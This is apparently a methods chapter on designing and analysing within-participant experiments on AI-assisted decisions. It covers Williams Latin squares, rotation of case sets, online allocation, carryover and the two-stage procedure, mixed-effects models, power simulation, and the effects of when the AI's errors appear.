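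A Latin square needs only as many sequences as there are conditions. Richardson, in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, describes it as a matrix with equal numbers of rows and columns. Each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. *PLanet* (2025) reports that R. A. Fisher developed the design for farming experiments. In a block experiment, each row is a sequence and each column is a block position. The easiest square to write shifts each row along by one: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

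That square balances each condition's position but not which condition comes immediately before it. D comes immediately before A in three of the four sequences, and never immediately before B or C. Suppose reading explanations in condition D teaches people something that raises their scores by 4 points in the next block. Condition A, the unaided one, would gain 3 points on average and B would gain none, so a true 6-point benefit from the AI's suggestion would look like 3 points. Checking that the groups are equal in size would not reveal this bias.

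### The Williams design

E. J. Williams published the solution in 1949, in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. For four conditions it is this square:

| Sequence | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Who follows whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | A→B, B→D, D→C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | B→C, C→A, A→D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | C→D, D→B, B→A |
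| 4 | D | A | C | B | D→A, A→C, C→B |

Four conditions make 12 ordered pairs, and each pair appears exactly once in the last column. Each condition still appears once in each position. D now comes immediately before A, B and C once each, so its 4-point carryover raises each of their averages by 1 point, and the comparison of A with B is correct again. D never follows itself, so its own average does not rise, and its comparisons with the other three are off by 1 point. Balance alone does not remove carryover that differs between conditions.

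The square uses conditions numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. The first sequence is 0, 1, *n* − 1, 2, *n* − 2 and so on, which for four conditions is 0, 1, 3, 2, or ABDC. Each further sequence adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with *n* becoming 0. In the four-condition square, the first sequence moves forward around the circle A, B, C, D, A by 1 (A to B), then 2 (B to D), then 3 (D to C). Each step size occurs once per row and starts from a different condition in each row, so no condition directly follows the same condition twice.

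The same method fails with an odd number of conditions. The steps would have to be 1, 2, …, *n* − 1 in some order, which add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. When *n* is odd, that sum is a whole number of trips around the circle, so the sequence would end on the condition it started with. With three conditions, for example, steps of 1 and 2 lead from A back to A.

The remedy is to add a second square with the same sequences in reverse. For three conditions, ABC, BCA and CAB contain A→B, B→C and C→A twice each and the opposite pairs never. Their reversals, CBA, ACB and BAC, supply the opposite pairs twice each. These six sequences are all the orders that exist, so with three conditions a Williams design and full counterbalancing are the same thing. With five conditions the saving is real, at 10 sequences in place of 120. (Single squares built by other methods exist for some larger odd numbers, such as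 9, but not for 3, 5 or 7.)

Zhou and colleagues used the six orders for their three kinds of task. They recruited 48 people from a university community, not an online panel, which is enough for eight per order. Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026), in *PTOLEMY*, list the same six orders for a comparison of three data analysis interfaces. They had 12 participants, so two people received each order and each interface appeared four times in each position. A planned design is especially useful with samples this small, but a single dropout would have left one order with only one person.

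A Williams design balances carryover only from the immediately preceding condition. In the four-condition square above, A comes exactly two blocks before B once and before D once, but never before C. Researchers who expect a condition's influence to last through an intervening block have a reason to prefer all 24 orders. With two or three conditions, they may as well use every order. With four conditions and a few hundred participants, either scheme works, and the choice usually depends on how many other things need balancing. With five or more conditions, full counterbalancing is rarely practical.

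### Assigning cases to conditions

Even perfectly counterbalanced sequences leave the comparison biased if one condition gets easier cases. Suppose the researchers divide the 40 biographies into four sets of ten, and participants score 10 points higher on set 1 than on the others. If set 1 is always used in the unaided condition, a true 6-point benefit from the AI's suggestion would appear as a 4-point loss. Rotating the sets so that each condition gets set 1 for a quarter of the participants would raise all four conditions by 2.5 points and leave the differences between them unchanged.

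The simplest way to pair each condition with each set is to keep the sets in a fixed order and use the Williams sequences to vary the order of conditions. Everyone sees set 1 in block 1, set 2 in block 2, and so on. Across the sequences, each condition appears once in each position, so it is also paired with each set once. Researchers can still compare conditions with this design, but they cannot isolate the practice effect, because set 4 always comes last. If accuracy is higher in the final block, they cannot tell whether people improved or the biographies were easier.

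Rotating the sets as well solves that problem. These are the four schedules for the sequence ABDC, where a schedule is a sequence together with the cases that go in each block:

| Schedule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, set 1 | B, set 2 | D, set 3 | C, set 4 |
| 2 | A, set 2 | B, set 3 | D, set 4 | C, set 1 |
| 3 | A, set 3 | B, set 4 | D, set 1 | C, set 2 |
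| 4 | A, set 4 | B, set 1 | D, set 2 | C, set 3 |

Doing the same for the other three sequences makes 16 schedules. Across them, every condition is paired with every set exactly once in every position, and nobody sees a biography twice. Each set should contain the same number of wrong suggestions, here two out of ten, or the AI will be more accurate in some blocks than in others. The sample size should be a multiple of 16. The planned 200 participants would be 12.5 per schedule, so the researchers should recruit 192 or 208.

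In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had a particularly strong reason to keep cases apart, because they compared how well people solve maths problems with how well they grade other people's solutions, and anyone who had solved a problem would already know the answer when grading it. The four tasks were solving, grading sound solutions, grading solutions with wrong answers, and grading solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They split 60 problems into four buckets of 15 and used a Latin square to pair buckets with tasks in four versions of the study. The survey platform Qualtrics randomly assigned each of the 195 Prolific participants to one version. Each person did three problems per task, with a different bucket for each task, so none of their 12 problems repeated.

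Participants solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the solutions with faulty reasoning. One easy bucket of problems could have produced a gap of about 6 points, but rotating the buckets rules that out. Half the participants solved first and half graded first, so solving always came at the start or end of the session. This order doesn't bias the comparison if people improve or tire at a steady rate, because solving and grading have the same average position, but it can if accuracy drops sharply in the last few minutes.

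Instead of using fixed sets, researchers can draw cases at random for each participant. Guo and colleagues drew seven conversations per block from a large collection, separately for each person. In their statistical model, conversation difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.48 on the log-odds scale, which is about 12 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. If each condition had used one fixed set of seven, chance differences in difficulty between two sets would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points (12 × √2/√7), regardless of the number of participants. With a new draw for each of 232 participants, that standard deviation falls below half a point.

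Random draws need a pool much larger than the number of cases each participant sees. The software must draw all of a participant's cases together and then divide them among the blocks. If it samples from the full pool separately for each block, some participants will see the same case twice.

### Balancing errors as well as cases

Many experiments on AI advice also need to control where in the sequence the AI's errors occur. Each added factor multiplies the number of possible schedules, so researchers soon have to settle for balancing each factor separately.

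Zhou and colleagues balanced the order of tasks with the Williams design, and then the order of the two ways of checking within each task. They placed the agent's error early, in the middle or late, except in the shorter shopping tasks, which had no middle position. Each person also did one extra trial without an error, so that people would not expect one every time, and the researchers varied its task and way of checking across participants. Crossing all of these layers would take thousands of schedules, too many for 48 people. Balancing each layer separately makes it even across the whole group, but particular combinations may be uneven. Checking along the way saved 13.5% of the time overall, but that figure depended on the mix of error locations. It saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, and it was 4.5% slower when the error came late.

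*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fit more into fewer schedules. It tested whether people examine a chatbot's advice less carefully after the chatbot has asked them clarifying questions. Half the participants got the questions. Everyone completed three of six everyday scenarios, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Of the chatbot's three responses, one met all the requirements in its scenario and two each broke a requirement. For people who got the questions, one error was in a part of the decision the questions had covered and the other was in a part they had not.

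Each scenario had three places for an error, which makes 18 possible errors. Scenario order, type of response and place of error can combine in 6,480 ways, and Zheng and colleagues chose 18 schedules from them. The arithmetic shows how the balance works:

- The 18 schedules contain 36 errors, so each of the 18 errors appears twice, once in a part covered by the questions and once in a part not covered.
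- They contain 18 error-free responses, three for each scenario.
- They have 54 slots for scenarios, so each of the six scenarios comes first, second and third three times each.

Participants who got the questions accepted 60% of responses with an error in a covered part and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Some errors were surely easier to spot than others, but every error appeared in both conditions, so that cannot explain the gap. The schedules have 36 transitions from one scenario to the next, but six scenarios make 30 ordered pairs, so the pairs cannot all occur equally often. This imbalance seems acceptable when the scenarios are as different as earbuds and apartments.

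### Allocating participants to sequences

In a laboratory, a researcher can assign schedules in order from a list as participants arrive. Online, dozens of participants may arrive within minutes and some will leave without finishing, so the software needs a rule for when a place on a schedule counts as taken.

| The place counts as taken when the participant … | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| opens the page | Visitors who never begin use up places |
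| starts the study | People who leave midway use up places |
| finishes the study | Early arrivals can pile into the same sequence |
| starts, but the place reopens if they leave or run out of time | Someone may come back after their place has gone |

A researcher describes unequal group sizes in *Block-randomization failure*, a post on the support forum for the experiment software Inquisit. The program assigned eight conditions in rotation by participant number. Most visitors received a number but never clicked "Start", and some conditions ended up with far more participants than others.

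Counting only people who finish fails when many arrive together. Suppose 60 people start the biography study in the first ten minutes after it opens. The session takes 25 minutes, so nobody has finished and all four counters are still at zero. A program that picks the sequence with the lowest count, and takes the first on the list when there is a tie, assigns all 60 people to ABDC. Choosing at random among tied sequences avoids this but gives no better balance than random order until people start to finish. Even with a count of starts, two people who arrive at the same instant can get the same place if the program reads the counter for both before updating it. Reading and updating the counter in a single database transaction prevents this.

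Researchers can build these sequences in ReVISit 2, a free framework for running experiments in a web browser. They describe the study in a text file that lists its parts and the order of each block. The order can be fixed, random, based on a Latin square, or determined by a function that uses earlier answers (Cutler, Wilburn and colleagues, 2025, *ReVISit 2*). Before launch, researchers can click through the sequences that successive participants would get. It helps to write out the sequences at this stage and count how often each condition follows each of the others, because the software does not check whether a design is sound.

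reVISit counts a place in its Latin square as taken when someone starts, so people who leave early unbalance the design. Cutler and colleagues had this problem in a study of 20 design experts recruited through social media, where many people click a link and then leave. Prolific participants who return a study, giving up their place before finishing, cause the same imbalance. Researchers can restore the balance by rejecting incomplete entries by hand. In 2025 the team planned to add a time limit that would reject them automatically and a plug-in that would reopen places returned on Prolific. In June 2026, *reVISit Tutorial*, by Wilburn, Shrestha and colleagues, listed a live monitor and a way to review and reject data among the software's features. Researchers should test what happens to an abandoned place in the version they install.

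Cutler and colleagues recommend random order for small samples and for recruitment through social media. This advice is slightly odd, because chance imbalance is greatest in small samples. If people leave for reasons unrelated to their sequence, a Latin square with many dropouts should still be at least as balanced, on average, as random order. The forum researcher's assignment had become "in practice, fully random", which is disappointing but no worse than using random order from the start. Reopening the places that dropouts leave is a better fix than switching to random order.

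For another experiment, Cutler and colleagues avoided the problem by posting each condition as a separate Prolific study with 30 places. This guarantees the group sizes but gives up random assignment, so the groups may differ, especially if the listings open at different times. Zheng and colleagues got equal numbers by using Prolific's TaskFlow tool, which distributes participants among versions of a study. Their final sample had ten people on each of the 18 schedules, five with clarifying questions and five without. Since 188 people completed the study and eight failed attention checks, the researchers presumably replaced the eight on the same schedules.

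### Checking the balance after exclusions

Exclusions can remove more participants from one sequence than another even if the allocation was perfectly balanced, so researchers should count the participants who remain in the analysis by sequence, and by condition and case set. Guo and colleagues, for example, planned to exclude anyone who left any of the 28 predictions unfinished, gave the same answer throughout more than one block, or had a median response time under five seconds.

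Moderate imbalance does less damage than one might fear. Suppose the biography researchers start with 50 people on each Williams sequence and lose 20 of those on DACB. Suppose also that practice adds 2 points per block, so that accuracy is 0, 2, 4 and 6 points higher in blocks 1 to 4. With equal groups, each condition would gain 3 points on average. With the unequal groups, the gains are:

| Condition | Average gain from practice |
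|---|---|
| A | 3.1 points |
| B | 2.7 points |
| C | 2.9 points |
| D | 3.3 points |

Losing 40% of the participants in one sequence has shifted the worst-affected comparison, D against B, by about 0.7 points. Including block position in the statistical model removes most of this shift if practice helps about equally in every condition. Guo and colleagues included block position from the start. Zheng and colleagues left scenario order out of most of their models, then added it as a check and found that the test results did not change. Randomly discarding participants until every sequence has 30 would restore the balance, but that would mean dropping 60 of the 180.

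A more serious problem is that the 20 people who dropped out of DACB may differ from the 30 who stayed. If starting with explanations drove away less patient people, those who remain are not comparable with the other groups. In that case, refilling the sequence to 50 would even out the group sizes but only add more patient people. Researchers should therefore report how many people started and finished each sequence.

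Without those counts, a reader can sometimes detect missing participants from the degrees of freedom. A paired *t*-test on *n* people has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Zhou and colleagues report 47 for both shopping and image editing, which fits their 48 participants, but 40 for Overcooked, which implies 41. Their combined test has 143, which fits 48 people each contributing data for all three tasks. These figures cannot all be right, and if seven people are missing from Overcooked, that task no longer has eight people per order.

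## Carryover between blocks and how to analyse it

Counterbalancing gave the right answer in the earlier biography example because only practice carried over from the first block to the second. People who have just worked with an AI may also have learned a useful cue from its suggestions or lost the habit of reading closely. If so, counterbalancing no longer guarantees a correct comparison.

### What counterbalancing cancels

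Participants work without AI in condition A and see the AI's suggestion in condition B. Let *a* and *b* be the average accuracy in A and B when each comes first, and let *p* be the gain in accuracy from practice by the second block. Let *c*(A) be any further change in second-block accuracy caused by having done A first, and *c*(B) the same for B.

| Sequence | Block 1 | Block 2 | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
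| A then B | *a* | *b* + *p* + *c*(A) | (*b* − *a*) + *p* + *c*(A) |
| B then A | *b* | *a* + *p* + *c*(B) | (*b* − *a*) − *p* − *c*(B) |

With half the participants in each sequence, the estimate is the average of the last column:

Estimate = (*b* − *a*) + [*c*(A) − *c*(B)]/2

Counterbalancing cancels practice effects, as in the earlier example, but it cancels carryover only if the carryover is equal in both directions. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers.

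Suppose people score 60% unaided and 72% with the AI, and gain 4 points from practice. Suppose also that having already seen the AI raises their unaided score by another 6 points, and that nothing carries over from the unaided block.

| Sequence | Block 1 | Block 2 | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 60% | 72 + 4 = 76% | 16 points |
| B then A | 72% | 60 + 4 + 6 = 70% | 2 points |

The estimate is 9 points, but the true effect is 12. The estimate is too low because people learned from using the AI, which raised their later unaided scores. If using the AI had instead made people 6 points worse unaided, the two differences would be 16 and 14, and the estimate would be too high at 15. If the AI's effect is small, carryover can reverse the sign of the estimate. With a true effect of 2 points and the same 6-point carryover, the estimate would be −1.

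### When everyone gets the same order

If everyone did the unaided block first, the estimate would be 16 points, which is 4 too high. In this example, counterbalancing only reduces the error from 4 points to 3. But the counterbalanced data also allow a correct comparison between the two groups' first blocks (72% and 60%), which is impossible with a fixed order.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, used a random order for one cybersecurity task and a fixed order for another. In the phishing task, 34 people judged six emails, three alone and three with a chatbot's help, and the researchers randomly assigned which came first. In the intrusion-detection task, 24 people who knew some computer science judged four samples of network traffic, always two alone and then two with a chatbot. The researchers say they fixed the order because the task was complex and they wanted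 to avoid fatigue and confounding effects under high mental load.

This reason is weak because both orders involve the same amount of work, so reversing the order for half of the participants would not have tired anyone more. If the worry was that people would struggle to learn the task and the chatbot at the same time, a few practice samples would have helped.

The fixed order matters for one of the paper's main findings. With the chatbot, people's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks they caught, rose from 0.81 to 0.84 in the phishing task and from 0.65 to 0.77 in the intrusion task. Tariq and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the harder task. But people always used the chatbot second in the intrusion task, so any practice effect would add to the measured gain, and phishing scores did rise over the session in both orders. The two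 tasks also used different language models.

Tariq and colleagues suggest that the chatbot taught people something too, because those who started with it did better on the emails they later judged alone. In the notation above, unaided accuracy in the second block minus unaided accuracy in the first is *p* + *c*(B). In the worked example this is 10 points, of which only 6 come from the AI. Separating *p* from *c*(B) requires a group that works unaided throughout.

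### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists call unequal carryover asymmetric transfer. Poulton and Freeman described it in 1966 in *Unwanted asymmetrical transfer effects with balanced experimental designs*. The effect of A on a later B can differ in size from the effect of B on a later A, which biases the comparison even in a balanced design. Poulton later advised researchers to avoid within-participants designs or to back them up with between-participants results. Greenwald considered that too strict, but agreed that counterbalancing only partly solves the problem, because interference may occur in only one direction.

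Carryover is normally expected to run one way when one of the conditions is no treatment. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (2015) explains that patients who take a placebo first are unlikely to carry anything into the second period, but those who take the active drug first may still feel its effects while on the placebo, which then appears to work. An unaided block is like the placebo and leaves little behind except practice, while an AI block can leave knowledge, habits and an opinion of the AI. When both conditions involve an AI, such as one with explanations and one without, either can carry over, and the direction of the bias is harder to predict.

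Two experiments from 2026 show how an AI can affect people after they stop using it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six pieces of Java code, three with a chatbot and three without, and took a short quiz without the chatbot after each one. Throughout, they pressed a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated. Slower presses indicate a heavier mental load. Students were 12.7% slower while reading with the chatbot than without it, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed. Some students had skimmed the code and read the chatbot's explanation, so they may have had more left to work out in the quiz. That kind of carryover might not reach the next piece of code. The researchers also opened a new chat session for each task to prevent carryover, but students could still remember earlier tasks.

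Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, made later behaviour the main outcome. Prolific participants made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before they saw the AI's advice. The experiment had three stages:

- In tasks 1 and 2, everyone received advice.
- In tasks 3 to 6, one group received no advice on two randomly chosen tasks. The control group received advice on all four, and on two of them the AI recommended an alternative that was also sound.
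- In tasks 7 and 8, both groups received advice under identical rules. The AI always recommended an option other than the participant's own, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

The analysis included 455 of the 600 people recruited. Among the 115 who rated their own financial expertise highest, 53% accepted the advice in the last two tasks if the AI had earlier abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, the figures were 68% and 73%. The difference in abstention's effect between the two groups was statistically significant.

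The effects of +15 and −5 points average to almost exactly zero when weighted by group size. A test for carryover in the whole sample would probably have found nothing, although two missing pieces of advice had apparently changed how a quarter of the participants treated the AI.

The two groups also read different instructions, and the AI disagreed with the control group more often. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether either difference could explain the result. Self-rated experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention, and the number of disagreements did not predict later acceptance. However, the comprehension quiz came after random assignment and left 213 people in the control group and 242 in the other, so exclusions may have made the groups a little less comparable.

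The same layout can measure carryover in the biography experiment. A random half of participants would have the AI for the first 20 biographies, and everyone would do the last 20 without it. With the numbers above, the groups would score 70% and 64% in the second block. The 6-point difference is the carryover (the skilling effect described earlier).

### The two-stage procedure

A counterbalanced experiment provides some evidence of carryover. In the worked example, people who had the AI first average 71% over their two blocks, and those who had it second average 68%. Everyone completes a block with the AI and a block without it, and everyone does a first and a second block, so the AI and practice add the same amount to each average. The 3-point gap must come from unequal carryover or from chance differences between the people assigned to each order.

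Medical statisticians once built a standard analysis on this gap, which Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, traces to a 1979 paper by Hills and Armitage:

1. Test whether the two sequences differ in their average over both blocks, usually at the 10% significance level.
2. If they do not, assume there is no carryover and compare the conditions using both blocks.
3. If they do, throw away the second block and compare the conditions using the first block alone.

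The drug company that Senn joined in 1987 had a program that ran all three steps and printed a single p-value.

The first test often misses carryover because it compares different people. With 200 participants and the spread of skill assumed in earlier sections, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The test would detect the 3-point gap only about 53% of the time, or about 20% of the time with 40 participants. A non-significant result is therefore a poor reason to assume that carryover is absent.

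Peter Freeman found a more serious problem in 1989, when he worked out how the whole procedure behaves and not just each test separately. The tests in steps 1 and 3 use much of the same data. In any experiment of this kind with two equal groups, the following holds exactly:

First-block difference = estimate from both blocks + gap between the sequences

In the example, 12 = 9 + 3. Suppose that there is no carryover and the AI has no effect, but the better readers happen to be assigned to the AI-first sequence. The gap between the two groups is large, so the researcher concludes in step 1 that there is carryover and turns to the first-block comparison. The same gap inflates that comparison, so the AI seems to help. It would not have inflated the estimate from both blocks, because that estimate compares people with themselves.

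Senn simulated 1,000 experiments with 24 patients each, no treatment effect and no carryover. A valid test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives. Always using both periods gave 50 and always using the first period alone gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. In 99 experiments, the test for carryover was significant and the procedure switched to the first period alone, which gave a false positive in 48 of them, or nearly half.

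Senn advises never using the procedure. He is less certain about whether to test for carryover at all, because there is no good rule for what to do after finding it. The decision about carryover has to rest on knowledge of the treatment, which for drugs means biology and pharmacology. In *The AB/BA crossover*, Senn adds that baseline measurements do not remove the need for assumptions about carryover.

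Researchers still use the two-stage procedure. Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, complained of still encountering it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* (2018) describes a plan to run two tests for carryover on each outcome and use only the first period if either was significant. *Clinical trial of insulin-like growth factor-1 in Phelan-McDermid syndrome* (2022) describes a preliminary test for carryover in a study with ten new participants, far too few to detect carryover unless it was very large.

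In an experiment on AI advice, the case for or against carryover depends on what participants could learn, much as it depends on pharmacology in a drug trial. Before collecting data, researchers should answer questions such as whether the AI reveals anything that people could use without it, and whether people find out when it was wrong. They should use the answers to choose and preregister one main analysis. They can also report the other analysis, as long as the results do not decide which one is the main analysis. If a paper reports only a first-block result and justifies this with a significant test for carryover, readers should give the p-value of the first-block result almost no weight.

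### Choosing a remedy

Greenwald notes that a break between blocks helps only to the extent that the carryover effect is temporary. Medical researchers can wait for a first treatment to wear off because drugs leave the body. In an online experiment, a five-minute break may relieve tiredness, but someone who has learned that a certain phrase indicates a professor will still know it afterwards. A gap of weeks gives people more time to forget, but some participants drop out, as happened in the medical annotation experiment.

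**Using new cases in the second block** stops people from reusing remembered answers, and there is rarely a good reason not to do it. People can still apply a general lesson from the first block to the new cases, so the 6-point carryover in the example could occur even though no biography appears twice.

**Long practice before the first block** may reduce carryover, because people who have already stopped improving may have little left to learn from the AI. Greenwald recommends it when the question is about practised performance. It lengthens the session, however, and the result may not apply to beginners.

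**Analysing the first block alone.** This avoids carryover but, as noted earlier, is less precise.

A different design can prevent or reduce carryover between conditions. If each person does only one condition, nobody switches, so nothing can carry over from one condition to the other. In the compromise design described earlier, everyone starts with an unaided block and a random half then get the AI. People therefore switch only from no AI to AI, and little should carry over in that direction.

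The table compares these options for 200 people who judge 40 biographies each, using the effects from the worked example. Total error combines bias and standard error.

| Design and analysis | Expected estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone unaided, then everyone with AI | 16 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Counterbalanced, both blocks | 9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Counterbalanced, first block alone | 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
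| Everyone unaided, then AI for a random half | 12 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One condition per person | 12 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The fourth row assumes that the analysis includes the first score as a covariate, and the last row assumes that steady use does not change how much the AI helps.

Using both blocks is better when there is less carryover or there are fewer people. With 200 participants, using both blocks gives a lower total error than using the first block alone if the two carryovers differ by less than about 3.5 points. With 50 participants, the threshold is about 7 points. A panel study that expects people to learn from the AI should therefore avoid the counterbalanced design, since it can recruit enough people for the alternatives. In a study with 30 radiologists, counterbalanced blocks may still give the more accurate answer, and the researchers should state how much carryover would overturn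 that answer.

### A regression model for the blocks

A regression can use every trial instead of one average per block. A suitable model for whether a participant judges a case correctly is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁(condition) + β₂(position) + β₃(sequence) + β₄(condition × position) + participant effects + case effects

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Position is whether a block comes first or second. The next table shows what each term measures, in percentage points, using the averages from the worked example. The two levels of condition and of position are coded as −½ and +½.

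| Term | In the example | What can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | +9 | The AI's effect, averaged over both positions |
| Position | +7 | Practice or fatigue, plus the average carryover |
| Sequence | +3 for AI first | Unequal carryover, or more skilled people in one group |
| Condition × position | −6 | The AI helps less in the second block |

The position term shows 7 points although practice added only 4, because it also contains half of the 6-point carryover.

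With two conditions and two blocks, researchers cannot estimate the sequence and condition-by-position terms separately. Condition and position together determine the sequence, so the two terms describe the same pattern (the −6 is twice the 3, with the sign reversed). The software will drop one term or report an error, so it is best to leave out sequence in this design. Researchers can estimate both terms if they add groups that stay in one condition throughout.

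Senn and Hildebrand (1991) point out in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual* that carryover is just one form of condition-by-position effect, so finding such an effect does not prove carryover. The AI may instead be less useful to people who have had more practice. The choice of scale can also produce the effect. For example, a benefit of the same size in log-odds could raise accuracy from 60% to 72%, but from 80% to only 87%. Researchers should therefore report the four block averages alongside the statistical model.

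Researchers should also report the interval for the interaction, not just its p-value. With 200 people, the interaction estimate of −6 has a standard error of about 3.5 and a 95% interval from about −13 to +1. The estimate is not statistically significant, but the interval includes carryover large enough to bias the main estimate by more than 6 points.

The meaning of the condition coefficient also depends on how the terms are coded. If the software codes the unaided condition and the first block as 0, the coefficient is the AI's effect in the first block alone, which is 12 here, not 9. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* (2023) uses a similar coding, with a carryover term that equals 1 only for control measurements in the second period. This coding gives 12 for the AI, 4 for practice and 6 for carryover, which are the values used to construct the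 example. The 12 is still only the first-block comparison, with its standard error of 2 points. The 4 and 6 are correct only if practice helps equally in both conditions and nothing carries over from the unaided block.

Leaving position out of the model reduces statistical power, as Pollatsek and Well show, even when counterbalancing has made the average correct. In the example, participants' differences centre on 16 in one sequence and 2 in the other. Without position in the model, that gap adds to the noise, and the experiment needs about 25% more people for the same precision.

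### Random effects for participants and cases

A random effect treats the participants, or the cases, as a sample from a larger population. A random intercept for participants accounts for some people being better at the task than others. A random slope for condition accounts for the AI helping some people more than others. Senn and Hildebrand describe this variation as the counterpart of carryover and say it has received little attention.

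Leaving out the slope can make results look far too certain when each person contributes many measurements. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, had 60 students program for up to 20 minutes with ChatGPT and up to 20 without, in counterbalanced order. Their model included condition, task order and their interaction, and they also analysed the first and second tasks separately. In the first task, a brain-activity measure of mental load was lower with the AI than without it. In the second, students blinked more with the AI. An effect may be the same size in both tasks even if it is significant in only one, so the interaction is the right test of whether the effect differs between them.

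But Burelli and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping one-minute windows, roughly 96 per full-length task, and their model included only a random intercept for each participant. A student who happened to be calmer in one task would be calmer in most of its windows, and the model would treat each window as separate evidence. The single-task analyses mostly avoid this problem, because each student has only one condition within a task and the intercept accounts for what their windows have in common.

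The model should also include random effects for cases, for a similar reason. The researchers want to know whether the AI helps with biographies in general, and the 40 in the experiment are only a sample. Suppose the AI's benefit varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 10 points, even after accounting for which suggestions are wrong. With 40 biographies, the standard error from this variation is 10/√40, or 1.6 points, however many people take part. Adding the 1.0 point from sampling 200 participants brings the total standard error to about 1.9, because the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A model without case effects would give a standard error of about 1.0. With 2,000 participants, that figure would fall to 0.3, while the true standard error would stay above 1.6. Adding biographies would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than adding participants.

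A random intercept for cases covers only differences in difficulty, which largely cancel if each case appears equally often in both conditions. If the AI helps more on some cases than others, the model also needs a random slope for condition across cases. It should also include whether the AI's suggestion was right, because a wrong suggestion usually lowers accuracy and the slope would otherwise absorb that difference. With only a handful of cases, like White and colleagues' six pieces of code, the model can barely estimate this variation, and the conclusions should not extend far beyond the cases used.

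### Setting the sample size by simulation

Standard formulas for sample size do not cover a model with carryover, two kinds of random effects and some dropout. Researchers can instead generate artificial data and analyse them as they plan to analyse the real data:

1. Choose values for accuracy in each condition, practice, carryover, and the variation between people and between cases.
2. Generate one artificial experiment, with the planned sequences, case sets and a realistic number of dropouts.
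3. Fit the planned model and record the estimate, its interval and whether it is significant.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Change the number of people or cases until the power is high enough, usually 80% or 90%.

Step 3 should record the estimate because power alone can mislead. With 200 people and the carryover from the worked example, a counterbalanced experiment would find a significant effect almost every time, but the estimates would centre on 9 instead of 12. Researchers should also run the simulation with the AI's effect set to zero and check that about 5% of the results are false positives. This check would have shown that the two-stage procedure produces too many.

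The simulation also shows that the experiment is too small to reliably detect the condition-by-position effect of −6. Detecting it with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 520 people, before allowing for variation between cases.

White and colleagues ran 500 simulations and found that the smallest effect they could detect with 20 students at 80% power was a 5.9% change in reaction time. Their model had random intercepts for students and pieces of code but no random slopes, so the simulation assumed that the chatbot slows every student equally. If it does not, the smallest detectable effect is larger than 5.9%. Repeating the simulation with two or three plausible values for the slopes would show how much larger.

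Pilot data can supply some of the starting values. Wolczynski and colleagues used estimates from a 113-person pilot to set the size of their main experiment. A pilot of that size gives a reasonable idea of how much people vary, but only a rough estimate of the effect, especially for a difference between subgroups. If the pilot overestimates the effect by chance, the main experiment will be too small. It is safer to take the variation from the pilot and set the effect to the smallest one that would matter in practice.

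## When the AI's errors and its advice appear

The sequence and the case sets determine which condition a participant meets in each block, but not when the AI's errors and advice appear within it. In the biography experiment, the AI's four wrong suggestions can fall anywhere among the 20 trials. Every suggestion, right or wrong, can appear with the biography or only after the participant has given a first answer. Either choice can change how much people rely on the AI, even if its accuracy and the cases stay the same.

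### Bad starts and bad finishes

Psychologists distinguish two ways order can distort a judgement. In a primacy effect, people give too much weight to what they saw first, so they keep distrusting an AI that started badly even after it improves. In a recency effect, they give too much weight to what they saw last, so late errors reduce their trust in the AI more than early ones.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared the two most extreme orders. They showed participants 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels (47.5%) were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 after every five images. The researchers recruited 116 people and analysed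 data from 111. About half of the 111 were novices, mostly computing students, and the rest had at least a year of university coursework in entomology.

Experts who saw the wrong labels first reported much lower trust on average, and their trust rose only slightly as the AI improved. One noticed the improvement but wrote that by then "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Experts who saw the right labels first began with high trust, which fell as the errors appeared. Novices kept trusting the AI in either order and greatly overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell a wrong label from a right one.

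Part of the difference in experts' average trust comes from averaging ratings made before they had seen all the labels. A judge whose trust always equalled the share of right labels so far would have no order bias. With the right labels first, this judge's eight ratings would be 100%, 100%, 100%, 95%, 76%, 63%, 54% and 47.5%, which average 80%. With the wrong labels first, they would be 0% four times, then 16%, 30%, 40% and 47.5%, which average 17%, a difference of 63 points. Researchers can compare people who have seen the same evidence only by using judgements made after the last image.

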